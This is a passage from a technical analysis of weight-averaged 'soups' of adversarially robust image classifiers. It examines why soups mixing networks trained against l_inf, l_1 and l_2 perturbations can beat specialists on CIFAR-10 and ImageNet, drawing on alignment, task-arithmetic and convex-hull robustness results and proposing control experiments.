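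This is lowest at $t = 0.1$, where the soup beats the specialist by 0.15 points. The 1.5 comes from the gain Gowal and colleagues measured. The 12 is chosen to put the best weight at 0.9, but it is plausible, since a large network Croce and Hein tested lost 18 points from similar fine-tuning. Averaging alone is therefore a possible cause of the gain, but the calculation probably overstates its effect, because the two networks share most of their training and their scatter is unlikely to be independent.

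The explanation also fits the result that averaging the $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ models didn't beat the specialist. This pair differs most in robustness, so each model would be a poor addition to an average meant to resist the other's attack.

This evidence doesn't prove that averaging caused the CIFAR-10 gain. The two datasets provide only one comparison between an averaged and an unaveraged specialist, and the two experiments differed in almost every other way. A small benefit from $l_2$ training would produce the same curve on CIFAR-10 as averaging that cancels scatter.

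Averaging can't explain any of the ImageNet gain. For negative $t$, both $-3t$ and $15t^2$ are positive, so moving away from the second network only adds error. The gain must have another cause, such as a specialist that had not yet specialised enough.

### Two missing controls

Two further experiments would separate the effect of averaging from that of $l_2$ training. Both need a network that the 2023 paper doesn't include, $\theta_{\infty \to \infty}$, which is a copy of $\theta_\infty$ fine-tuned against $l_\infty$ attacks at the full radius. Its fine-tuning should be identical to that of $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ except for the attack.

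The first control is $\theta_{\infty \to \infty}$ on its own, which tests whether the extra epochs and the renewed high learning rate are enough to match the soup. More training can lower robust accuracy, which fell by 0.64 points when Gowal and colleagues doubled training from 200 epochs to 400. But they lengthened the schedule instead of raising the learning rate again at the end, so their result doesn't establish what ten more epochs would do here.

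The second control is the soup $w\,\theta_\infty + (1-w)\,\theta_{\infty \to \infty}$, which uses the same amount of training and the same averaging as the original soup but a different attack in fine-tuning. Experimenters would need to search the whole range of weights again, because the best weight should change. Without harm from $l_2$ training, the excess error in the calculation above becomes $1.5 - 3t + 3t^2$, which is lowest for an equal mixture and gives a gain of 0.75 points, five times as much as before. If the gain comes from averaging equally robust networks, the $l_\infty$ soup should clearly beat the original.

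| Result under $l_\infty$ attacks | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| $\theta_{\infty \to \infty}$ alone matches the $l_2$ soup | the extra training explains the gain |
| only the soup with $\theta_{\infty \to \infty}$ matches it | averaging explains the gain, and the $l_2$ training adds nothing |
| the $l_2$ soup beats both | $l_2$ training contributes something that more $l_\infty$ training does not |

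Even the last result would not prove that robustness had transferred from one norm to the other. Fine-tuning against $l_2$ might just move the network further from $\theta_\infty$ and make its mistakes more varied. Kiss and colleagues found gains on clean images near the ends of a line between independently trained networks, which suggests that a useful second network need not come from the same training run.

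On ImageNet, the second control should include weights above 1. If moving away from $\theta_{\infty \to \infty}$ also raised $l_\infty$ robustness, the gain from extrapolation would have little to do with moving away from $l_2$ training.

Batch normalisation could make either soup score badly. WideResNets contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's output using a mean and a variance recorded during training, and these statistics may not suit an averaged network. Pan found that averaged checkpoints with outdated statistics scored no better than chance, and measured the statistics again on 4,096 training images before testing. A fair comparison would do the same for the specialist, in case it changes the score.

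The controls would take little compute. Gowal and colleagues trained for 200 epochs in about an hour and a half on 32 processor cores built for machine learning, so ten more epochs would take about five minutes on the same hardware.

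## Does it matter which model the specialist is mixed with?

Kiss and colleagues showed that moving a trained network's weights a small distance towards those of another trained network can improve its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a random step of the same length has no effect. Their best mixtures contained about a tenth of the second network, like the CIFAR-10 soup with $w = 0.9$. They didn't use adversarial attacks in training or testing. But they ran controls that help distinguish between several explanations of a small gain, and nobody appears to have run these controls on robust soups.

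### Lining up the units

Before mixing two separately trained networks, Kiss and colleagues put their hidden units into matching order, a step called permutation alignment.

Suppose network A has two hidden units with incoming weights $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and network B has learned the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging position by position gives two identical units with weights $(1, 0.5)$, and both original units are lost. Swapping B's units first, together with their outgoing connections, makes the average the same as A.

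Real networks never match exactly, so the method looks for the reordering that gives the largest overlap between the weights:

$$\max_{P_1, \ldots, P_L} \; \sum_{\ell} \big\langle W_A^{(\ell)},\; P_\ell\, W_B^{(\ell)} P_{\ell-1}^{\top} \big\rangle.$$

Here $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights entering layer $\ell$, and $P_\ell$ reorders that layer's units. The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the example, the overlap of the incoming weights is 0 before the swap and $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$ after it. Crisostomi explains that finding the best reordering of all layers at once is intractable, so the usual algorithm improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed.

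*Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) proves that, for simple feed-forward networks, alignment lowers an upper bound on the loss along the straight line between two networks, though this doesn't guarantee that the loss itself is low. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* notes that earlier studies found a low-loss line also required very wide networks.

### Gains near the ends of the line

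Kiss and colleagues tested ResNet-20 networks of three widths, using a fixed share of the second network for each width. The share was 10% for the widest networks.

| What the network is mixed with | 4 times as wide | 8 times as wide | 16 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another network, aligned | +0.053 points | +0.118 points | +0.181 points |
| Another network, not aligned | −0.041 points | −0.041 points | −0.073 points |
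| An aligned network with about half its differences reversed | −0.081 points | −0.094 points | −0.077 points |
| A random point at the same distance | −0.009 points | −0.012 points | −0.002 points |

The gains appeared near both ends of the line, and accuracy dropped towards the middle. At the usual width and twice that width, the gains were negligible, and the loss barrier remained large even after alignment. On CIFAR-100, the widest networks gained 0.319 points with alignment and lost 0.007 without it. Beatrix Benkő worked on the subject in parallel and published *Quadratic effects of linear interpolation between permutation-aligned neural networks* (2026) in *Neural Networks*.

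Alignment mattered less in one set of experiments on Tiny-10, a small convolutional network without shortcut connections. Mixing in 0.3% to 1.5% of another network raised accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and the gains were about as large without alignment. So a trained network may help slightly even when its units are not in the same order as the specialist's, at least when very little of it is mixed in.

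Less accurate networks gained more from mixing. After 60 of the 250 training epochs, when the widest networks were about 90% accurate, mixing added 0.73 points, four times the final gain. Kiss and colleagues also damaged fully trained networks by setting 95% of their weights to zero, which lowered accuracy from about 94.5% to 75%. Mixing then added about 1.5 points. If the same holds under attack, a specialist that withstands attacks on only half the pictures has plenty of room to improve when mixed with a suitable partner.

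### Reversed differences and random noise

The control with reversed differences tests whether the step has to lead towards the other network. For each of B's weights, Kiss and colleagues chose at random, with equal probability, whether to keep it or move it to the opposite side of A's weight, at the same distance. If A's weight is 0.5 and B's is 0.7, the reversed weight is 0.3. Each weight in the new network is exactly as far from A's as B's was, but mixing the new network in lowered accuracy.

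These numbers allow rough, separate estimates of the step's benefit and harm. Let $t$ be the share of the other network, and suppose the gain is $bt - at^2, as in the parabola used earlier for robust error. Reversing half the differences at random should roughly cancel the benefit $bt$ and leave the harm $at^2$. For the widest networks at $t = 0.1$, this puts the harm at about 0.08 points and the benefit at about $0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26$ points. These are only estimates, because random reversals also change how the weights interact. They imply that a step of the same length directly away from B would lose about a third of a point.

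Kiss and colleagues also tested whether mixing helps just by adding noise to the network's outputs. The mixture's scores are close to A's scores multiplied by a constant. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change any label, so the gain must come from the remaining differences. When they replaced these differences with random noise of the same average size, accuracy fell by about 0.02 points compared with A. When they also matched how the size of the differences varied with the score, it fell by about 0.09 points. The changes caused by mixing therefore aren't random with respect to the correct labels.

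### The mixture doesn't copy its partner

Kiss and colleagues tested whether B helps by correcting A on pictures that B classifies better. They compared the mixture with B and with a third network, C, that was not in the mixture. Of the roughly 60 test pictures on which the mixture corrected A, B labelled 41 correctly and C labelled 39 correctly. On the roughly 40 pictures that A labelled correctly but the mixture got wrong, the mixture's label matched B's in 10 cases and C's in 11.

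When the mixture disagreed with A, it chose A's second-ranked label on 111 of about 120 pictures. Kiss and colleagues suggest that B provides a good direction for adjusting A's decisions, and that the mixture doesn't inherit B's answers.

This makes mixing weights different from mixing outputs. If A and B are mixed by their outputs, the scores for a picture $x$ move straight from A's towards B's:

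$$f_A(x) + t\,\big(f_B(x) - f_A(x)\big).$$

If weight mixing did the same, the change in scores, $f_{\text{mixture}}(x) - f_A(x)$, would point in the same direction as $f_B(x) - f_A(x)$. Kiss and colleagues measured the angle between the two changes and found it was large near A. The two methods have similar accuracy near the ends of the line, but their best results differ. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures not used to choose the mixing shares.

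| Method | After 60 epochs | After 250 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Network A alone | 89.97% | 94.95% |
| Mixed weights | 91.27% | 95.16% |
| Mixed outputs | 92.37% | 95.79% |
| Mixed weights, then mixed outputs with B | 92.61% | 95.85% |

For fully trained networks, mixing weights achieved about a quarter of the improvement from mixing outputs. Combining the two methods was slightly better than mixing outputs alone, which suggests that mixing weights adds something that mixing outputs doesn't. However, the difference at 250 epochs was only 0.06 points.

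Robust soups may behave more like ensembles, because a base model and its fine-tuned copy are probably much closer together than two separately trained networks. If so, the predictions of $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ would influence the soup directly, and that model's $l_2$ training could matter more than what B had learned did here. Measuring the angle between the two changes in scores on attacked images would show how far this is true.

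### How close is the parallel with the robust soup?

The resemblance to the soup with $w = 0.9$ is partly a coincidence. Kiss and colleagues mixed equally accurate networks trained for the same objective, so without a barrier on the line between them, the best mixture should be near the middle. It is near the ends because the networks' units fit together poorly in between, which lowers accuracy. In the robust soup, the units should fit well, but the second network is worse against $l_\infty$ attacks, which is enough to keep its best share small. A 10% share also moves the weights a different distance in each case because the lines differ in length.

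Networks with a common ancestor can gain from mixing too. *Linear Weight Interpolation Leads to Transient Performance Gains* reports that mixtures of copies of one network, trained with different random noise, performed significantly better than the copies. The gain disappeared with further training, as the mixtures stopped improving or got worse. If robust soups behave the same way, a soup's lead over its specialist could disappear after a few more epochs of $l_\infty$ training.

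A much weaker partner can also help. Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, started with CLIP, which scored 63.3% on ImageNet, and two fine-tuned copies that scored 78.2% and 78.4%. Averaging the copies gave 79.0%. They then searched for better mixtures by moving each candidate towards or away from the original CLIP, and reached 79.5%. They chose the mixture using separate images, so selection on the test set can't explain the extra half point. The chosen mixture also regained some of the original CLIP's accuracy on unusual images, which suggests that the useful steps were towards it.

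This resembles the case in which a soup of $\theta_\infty$ and $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ beats $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ under $l_2$ attacks. There, too, the specialist was fine-tuned from the other model, which is weaker against the attack. Averaging moves the specialist's weights back towards that original model, which may undo damage from fine-tuning. This explanation doesn't apply to $l_\infty$ attacks, because the specialist is then the original model.

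The most relevant experiment used adversarially trained networks and a partner trained against no attack at all. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a single layer of a robust network on unperturbed pictures, then mixed the result with the original. They chose the layer by a worst-case test. For each layer $i$, they looked for the change in its weights that raised the loss on attacked pictures the most, with the change limited to 10% of the size of the weights:

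$$\text{criticality}_i = \max_{\|\Delta\theta^{(i)}\| \le 0.1\,\|\theta^{(i)}\|} \; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta + \Delta\theta^{(i)}) - L_{\text{adv}}(\theta).$$

They then fine-tuned the layer with the lowest value. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, moving the weights the first part of the way towards the fine-tuned network raised both clean accuracy and robust accuracy, the latter by about 0.3 points. Fine-tuning a layer that was critical to robustness instead gave the worst trade-off between robust and clean accuracy.

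Zhu and colleagues conclude that what a network learns from clean pictures can also help it resist attacks. For soups, this means that a useful partner doesn't need training against a second kind of attack. However, a gain of 0.3 points is close to the smallest that the CIFAR-10 test set can detect, and changing one carefully chosen layer alters a network less than changing all of it.

### Extrapolation as subtraction

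The best ImageNet soup comes from subtracting part of the change that $l_2$ fine-tuning made to the weights, $\tau = \theta_{\infty \to 2} - \theta_\infty$. Adding and subtracting such changes is called task arithmetic, and research on it offers a way to interpret the result.

Crisostomi relates such changes to the slope of the loss. After one step of gradient descent on all the training pictures at once, with learning rate $\eta$, the change is $\tau = -\eta\,\nabla L_2(\theta_\infty)$, where $L_2$ is the loss under $l_2$ attacks. Subtracting $\tau$ is then a step *up* the $l_2$ loss. If $L_\infty$ is the test loss under $l_\infty$ attacks, adding a small share $t$ of $\tau$ changes it by about

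$$-t\,\eta\;\nabla L_\infty(\theta_\infty) \cdot \nabla L_2(\theta_\infty).$$

When the product of the two gradients is positive, the same small changes to the weights reduce both losses, and the best soup should contain some of the $l_2$ network. When it is negative, small steps that reduce one loss tend to increase the other, and subtracting some of the $l_2$ network should help. On this reading, the product was positive at the CIFAR-10 specialist and negative at the ImageNet one.

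The formula is only a guide, because fine-tuning takes many steps on small batches. Ten epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 3,900 steps at a high learning rate, and one epoch on ImageNet takes about 310. Crisostomi notes that the exact result has not been extended to small-batch training or to the Adam family of optimisers, which Croce and colleagues used on ImageNet.

Subtracting a model produced a much larger gain in another test in the 2023 paper. Croce and colleagues tested soups on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture and are labelled by shape. An ordinary network scored 30.5%, an adversarially trained one 59.5%, and the best soup 67.0%. In all five of the best soups, a member fine-tuned without attacks had a weight of −0.4, the lowest allowed. They suggest that this subtracts the ordinary network's reliance on texture. They chose and scored the soup on the same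 1,280 pictures, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gain of more than seven points.

The $l_2$ change could contain something similar that weakens $l_\infty$ robustness. For example, if $l_2$ fine-tuning raised clean accuracy at the expense of $l_\infty$ robustness, subtracting the change would raise $l_\infty$ robustness and lower clean accuracy. The ImageNet soups with $w$ above 1 would then have lower clean accuracy than the specialist, which is easy to check.

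But subtracting $\tau$ probably affects more than $l_2$ robustness. According to Crisostomi, task arithmetic works well when each change affects the network's outputs only on inputs from its own task. Attacks under $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ limits alter the same photographs, and both limits allow many of the same small perturbations, so a change learned from one attack will usually affect the network's outputs on the other.

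The change can also have useful and harmful parts. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) separates the changes made by fine-tuning on different datasets into a shared part and parts specific to each dataset. Adding the shared part of the changes learned from two digit datasets improved a network's recognition of traffic signs more than adding either complete change. If $\tau$ also has a part that helps against $l_\infty$ attacks and a part that hurts, the best mixing weight shows only which part is stronger near the specialist. So $l_2$ training may still transfer something useful on ImageNet, even with a weight above 1.

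*Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) transfers another kind of robustness between networks. It takes the weight change from training a network to tolerate weights stored at low precision and applies it to networks for other tasks. This makes it plausible that $l_2$ fine-tuning also produces a reusable weight change, but tolerating imprecise weights is quite different from resisting an attacker.

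### The measurement that would decide it

The decisive measurement is how $l_\infty$ robust accuracy changes when the same specialist takes equally long steps in different directions. Let $u$ be a direction of length one and $h$ the length of the step. Attacking the network afresh at $\theta_\infty + hu$ and $\theta_\infty - hu$ gives two numbers:

$$S = \frac{R_\infty(\theta_\infty + hu) - R_\infty(\theta_\infty - hu)}{2}, \qquad K = R_\infty(\theta_\infty) - \frac{R_\infty(\theta_\infty + hu) + R_\infty(\theta_\infty - hu)}{2}.$$

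$S$ is half the difference between the forward and backward steps' scores, and $K$ is the average drop from the specialist's score across the two steps. The gain from the forward step is $S - K$. If the specialist scores 50.0%, the forward step 50.2% and the backward step 49.6%, then $S = 0.3$, $K = 0.1$ and the gain is 0.2 points.

Experimenters should measure both numbers on several base models. For each base model, they should take steps towards $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$, the control $\theta_{\infty \to \infty}$, a copy fine-tuned on clean pictures, a version of $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ with half its differences reversed, and random points.

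If $S$ is similarly positive for all three fine-tuned copies and near zero for the reversed and random directions, that would mean any suitably trained partner would work. If $S$ is clearly largest for $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$, then $l_2$ training contributes something of its own. On ImageNet, $S$ should be negative for $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$. The cause is probably a side effect of fine-tuning if $S$ is negative for all three copies, or a conflict between the norms if it is negative only for $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$.

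The comparison with a third network can also be applied to robust soups. Experimenters could take the pictures on which the soup withstands an $l_\infty$ attack and the specialist doesn't, and count how many of them $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ still classifies correctly under attack on its own. They would then repeat the count with an $l_2$ fine-tuned copy of a different base model. Kiss and colleagues found almost no difference between B and C in their version of this test, so a clear lead for $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ would be evidence that the soup gets some of its robustness from the model mixed into it.

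## Why might training against one norm help against another?

Both pairs of norms that produced a win over a specialist on CIFAR-10 included $l_2$. There is a geometric reason to expect this, since the $l_2$ norm lies between $l_1$ and $l_\infty$. A classifier that resists both the evenly spread perturbations of an $l_\infty$ attack and the concentrated ones of an $l_1$ attack should also resist many $l_2$ perturbations, even if it never trained on any. The argument is exact only for very simple classifiers, and it explains gains against $l_2$ attacks much better than gains against $l_\infty$ attacks.

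### Blending two kinds of perturbation

An affine classifier multiplies each value in a picture by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total. Suppose a positive total means the correct label. Suppose also that the total stays positive under every perturbation in the $l_1$ ball, the set of all perturbations within the $l_1$ radius, and under every perturbation in the $l_\infty$ ball. Now take one perturbation from each ball and blend them, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

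$$\delta = \beta\,\delta_1 + (1-\beta)\,\delta_\infty.$$

The total under the blend is the same blend of two positive numbers, so it is also positive. The classifier therefore resists every such blend, including many that lie in neither ball. The set of all blends is the convex hull of the union of the two balls.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, worked out the radius of the largest $l_p$ ball that fits inside this hull:

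$$\epsilon_p = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\big(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\big)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$. With the usual CIFAR-10 radii, $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty = 12 \times 255/8 = 382.5$, so $\alpha = 0.5$ and the $l_2$ radius is

$$\epsilon_2 = \frac{12}{\sqrt{382.5 - 0.5 + 0.25}} \approx 0.614.$$

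The usual $l_2$ attack has a radius of 0.5, which is smaller than the guaranteed radius, so an affine classifier that resists both extreme attacks on a picture also resists the $l_2$ attack on it. Croce and Hein's later paper on fine-tuning gives the guaranteed radius as 0.6178, slightly more than the formula gives, but the conclusion is the same.

Without the blends, the guarantee is much weaker. The largest $l_2$ ball inside the union itself has radius

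$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} \approx 0.218.$$

The perturbation that sets this limit moves one value by 8 brightness levels and each of the other 3,071 by about one level. It is on the edge of both balls, so scaling it up slightly puts it outside both. The limit is smaller for larger pictures, which have more values, but the hull radius stays the same.

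| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet soups |
|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ radius | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| $l_1$ radius | 12 | 255 |
| Largest $l_2$ ball in the union | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Largest $l_2$ ball in the hull | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| $l_2$ radius of the attack | 0.5 | 4 |

On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues tested their soups at twice the largest $l_2$ radius the hull covers. An affine classifier fully robust to both extreme attacks could still fail at that radius, so the theorem can't fully explain why soups also had the highest $l_2$ robustness on ImageNet.

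Guarantees in the other direction are weak. Resisting the $l_2$ attack guarantees resistance up to less than a third of the $l_\infty$ radius on CIFAR-10 and about two thirds of it on ImageNet. Going by these numbers alone, $l_2$ training should help against $l_\infty$ attacks more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But the best $l_\infty$ soups had some of the $l_2$ network added on CIFAR-10 and some subtracted on ImageNet.

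### An example with two weights

Let $v$ be the weight vector of an affine classifier. The strongest $l_\infty$ attack moves every input value by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the classifier's score by $\epsilon\,\|v\|_1$. The strongest $l_1$ attack changes only the value whose weight is largest in absolute value, and lowers the score by $\epsilon\,\|v\|_\infty$. The strongest $l_2$ attack changes each value in proportion to its weight and lowers the score by $\epsilon\,\|v\|_2$. The norm that measures the damage is called the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms are each other's duals, and $l_2$ is its own.

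This gives a quick way to see where the hull radius comes from. Since $\sum v_i^2 \le \max|v_i| \sum |v_i|$,

$$\|v\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|v\|_\infty \,\|v\|_1.$$

If neither the $l_1$ nor the $l_\infty$ attack can lower the total by more than $m$, then $\|v\|_\infty \le m/\epsilon_1$ and $\|v\|_1 \le m/\epsilon_\infty$. An $l_2$ attack with radius $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$ therefore can't lower it by more than $m$ either. On CIFAR-10 this radius is also 0.614 to three decimal places, and the exact formula adds only a small correction.

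Now consider a single input, $x = (2, 1)$, and a classifier without a constant. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any label, so we can fix the total at 1:

$$2v_1 + v_2 = 1.$$

The smallest $l_p$ perturbation that changes the label then has size $1/\|v\|_q$, where $\|v\|_q$ is the dual norm of the weights $v$. The best specialist against each attack therefore has the weights with the smallest dual norm.

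| Weights | Smallest harmful $l_\infty$ perturbation | $l_2$ | $l_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1/2,\,0)$, the $l_\infty$ specialist | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| $(1/3,\,1/3)$, the $l_1$ specialist | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
| $(0.4,\,0.2)$, the $l_2$ specialist | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.50 |

The $l_\infty$ specialist relies entirely on the larger value, because every extra weight gives the attacker another value to exploit. The $l_1$ specialist spreads its reliance evenly, so that no single value is worth attacking more than another. The $l_2$ specialist is a compromise, and it is exactly a soup of the other two:

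$$0.4\,(1/2,\,0) + 0.6\,(1/3,\,1/3) = (0.4,\,0.2).$$

The mixture resists $l_2$ attacks better than either of its members, neither of which was trained against them. It matches the perfect $l_2$ specialist but can't beat it, because no allowed weights have a smaller $l_2$ norm. Against $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ attacks, the mixture's robustness falls between that of its members, as it did for the CIFAR-10 soups of models trained against those two norms.

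The match is exact because there are only two weights, so all the allowed classifiers lie on one line. With three weights and the input $(3, 2, 1)$, the smallest harmful $l_2$ perturbation is 3.00 for the $l_\infty$ specialist, 3.46 for the $l_1$ specialist and 3.67 for their best mixture, compared with 3.74 for a perfect $l_2$ specialist.

A soup can be more robust than a specialist that is imperfect. Suppose fine-tuning the $l_\infty$ specialist against $l_2$ attacks stops early, at $(0.45, 0.1)$, where the smallest harmful $l_2$ perturbation has size 2.17. A soup of four sevenths of this classifier and three sevenths of the $l_1$ specialist reaches $(0.4, 0.2)$, where that size rises to 2.24. Adding more of the $l_\infty$ specialist would lower it. In the three-model soups on CIFAR-10, $\theta_{\infty \to 1}$ could have helped $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ in the same way.

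Real training doesn't produce the extreme specialists in the table, even for affine classifiers. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that, when a flat boundary can separate the data, training converges to the classifier with the largest $l_2$ margin after the worst allowed perturbation. In the two-weight example, training against an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.5 would lead to about $(0.43, 0.14)$, not $(0.5, 0)$. Gradient descent therefore pulls every specialist partway towards the $l_2$ solution, and further when the training radius is small.

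### Strong features and weak features

A second argument is about why $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ might conflict while $l_2$ is compatible with both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied an artificial task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature usually equals $y$. The other $d$ features are weak. Each is a random number with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting $y$, but the sum of all $d$ is informative.

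With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.01$, an attacker must change one number by 2 to reverse the strong feature, and this change has size 2 in every norm. Reversing the average of the weak features means moving each of them by 0.02, which has an $l_\infty$ norm of 0.02, an $l_1$ norm of 200 and an $l_2$ norm of 2. An $l_\infty$ specialist should therefore use the strong feature, and an $l_1$ specialist should use the weak ones. Against $l_2$ attacks, the strong feature and the average of the weak ones are equally hard to reverse.

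Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do well against both $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ attacks in this task. With an $l_\infty$ radius of $2\eta$ and an $l_1$ radius of 2, the average of its two error rates is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. The result extends to other pairs of dual norms, but not to $l_2$ paired with itself. This suggests that the "similar threat models" of the 2023 paper may be norms that favour some of the same features, and $l_2$ shares some with both $l_1$ and $l_\infty$.

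The conflict is less extreme for photographs than in this task, since networks can resist $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ attacks on many of the same CIFAR-10 pictures, but it still lowers accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks jointly against both norms, at smaller radii than usual, and the better network scored 61.1% against the union of the two attacks. The weaker of the two specialists scored 66.2% against its own attack. The joint networks reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, so the difficulty was finding features that resist both attacks on *new* pictures.

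### Do networks behave like affine classifiers?

Many networks are piecewise affine, meaning they act as one affine classifier in a small region around each picture and as a different one in the next region. The convex hull theorem holds exactly only if the perturbations stay within one region. Croce and Hein (2019) used a training method that enlarges these regions. On CIFAR-10, they proved that a network resisted perturbations in all three norms on about 35% of test pictures, but only at radii of 2/255 for $l_\infty$, 2 for $l_1$ and 0.1 for $l_2$. The network also misclassified 47% of the unperturbed pictures. At the larger radii normally used, the theorem is only a rule of thumb.

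The rule held fairly well when Tramèr and Boneh attacked their jointly trained CIFAR-10 network with blends of $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ perturbations. Against an affine classifier, the blends would cause no more errors than using the stronger of the two separate attacks on each picture. The blends lowered the network's robust accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, so the network behaved almost like an affine classifier.

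Croce and Hein tested the prediction more directly by fine-tuning an $l_\infty$-robust ResNet-18 against $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ attacks with several pairs of radii. They chose the pairs so that the hull radius stayed at about 0.62, while the radius guaranteed by the union alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The resulting networks had similar $l_2$ robustness, as expected from the hull but not from the union. Croce and Hein also found that the $l_2$ perturbation was almost never the worst of the three from which MAX selects during training.

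The rule also predicts less protection against $l_2$ attacks that reach outside the hull. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the usual $l_2$ radius is 2, but the hull contains an $l_2$ ball of radius only about 1.7. Networks trained from scratch against the two extreme norms averaged 56.4% accuracy under $l_2$ attacks, compared with 65.7% for networks also trained against $l_2$ attacks and 70.7% for $l_2$ specialists. The $l_2$ attack on the ImageNet soups was much further outside the hull. In more recent work on joint training, *S2O* (2026) reports record union robustness on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii, and in both, the $l_2$ radius is larger than the hull radius.

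The argument has two further gaps when applied to soups. First, the theorem assumes that the classifier resists both extreme attacks on a given picture. The best three-model soup on CIFAR-10 withstood all three attacks on only 42.0% of pictures, while soups typically withstood $l_2$ attacks alone on more than 60%, so $l_2$ robustness must have another source on many pictures. Second, averaging weights is equivalent to averaging outputs for an affine classifier, but only approximately so for a deep network.

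### What a short fine-tuning transfers

Fine-tuning experiments show how robustness to one norm carries over to another without any averaging. Croce and Hein took a ResNet-18 trained against $l_\infty$ and fine-tuned it for three epochs with five methods of joint training. Two were MAX and the cheaper SAT, which Croce and colleagues also compared with their soups. The other three were:

- **AVG** runs all three attacks on every picture, like MAX, but trains on the average of the losses.
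- **MSD** builds a single perturbation. At each step of the attack, it tries an $l_\infty$, an $l_2$ and an $l_1$ step and keeps the most damaging.
- **E-AT**, their own method, uses only the two extreme norms. It runs one attack per batch and chooses more often the norm against which the network currently makes more errors. If the error rates are 60% under $l_1$ and 40% under $l_\infty$, it chooses $l_1$ for 60% of batches.

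The scores are averages over five random seeds.

| | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | $l_1$ | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| SAT | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| AVG | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| MAX | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

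All five methods raised $l_1$ robustness by about 40 points and $l_2$ robustness by at least 7, but lowered $l_\infty$ robustness by 3 to 5. E-AT did as well against $l_2$ attacks as the methods that trained on $l_2$ perturbations, which the geometry predicts. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) reports that quick fine-tuning also extends robustness to other norms when robustness is proven mathematically instead of tested with attacks, so weak attacks are unlikely to explain the transfer.

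When E-AT fine-tuning was extended to 15 epochs, the network overtook an $l_2$ specialist, scoring 69.5% under $l_2$ attacks compared with 68.7% for a ResNet-18 trained against $l_2$ from scratch. Its $l_\infty$ score was still only 44.9%. A network can thus beat an $l_2$ specialist without training on $l_2$ perturbations or averaging weights. The lead is small, though, and E-AT results vary by about half a point between seeds.

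Training against other norms also improved some existing $l_2$ specialists. Three epochs of E-AT raised the $l_2$ score of an $l_2$-trained ResNet-18 from 68.6% to an average of 69.5%. Stronger specialists, trained with extra data, got worse. A ResNet-50 fell from 73.4% to 70.4%, and a WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network, fell from 81.7% to 79.2%. This fits the idea that training against other norms can help a specialist only if it still has room to improve.

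The extra training may have mattered more than the change of norm. When Croce and Hein trained networks from scratch, no joint method beat the $l_2$ specialist on $l_2$ attacks. AVG came closest, scoring 68.4% to the specialist's 68.7% with a ResNet-18, and 68.0% to 70.9% with a WideResNet-28-10, the architecture of the CIFAR-10 soups. The wins came only after fine-tuning, which raised the learning rate again and added epochs that the specialist didn't get. The paper doesn't include the right control, which would have been three more epochs against $l_2$ alone.

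None of this suggests that training against another norm helps against $l_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. Every joint method lowered the $l_\infty$ specialist's $l_\infty$ score, and every network trained jointly from scratch scored lower than the specialist with the same architecture. The gain of the soup with $w = 0.9$ therefore needs a different explanation, such as the averaging itself, or a benefit from $l_2$ training that appears only when very little of the resulting weight change is mixed in.

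### A specialist's strength depends on its ancestor

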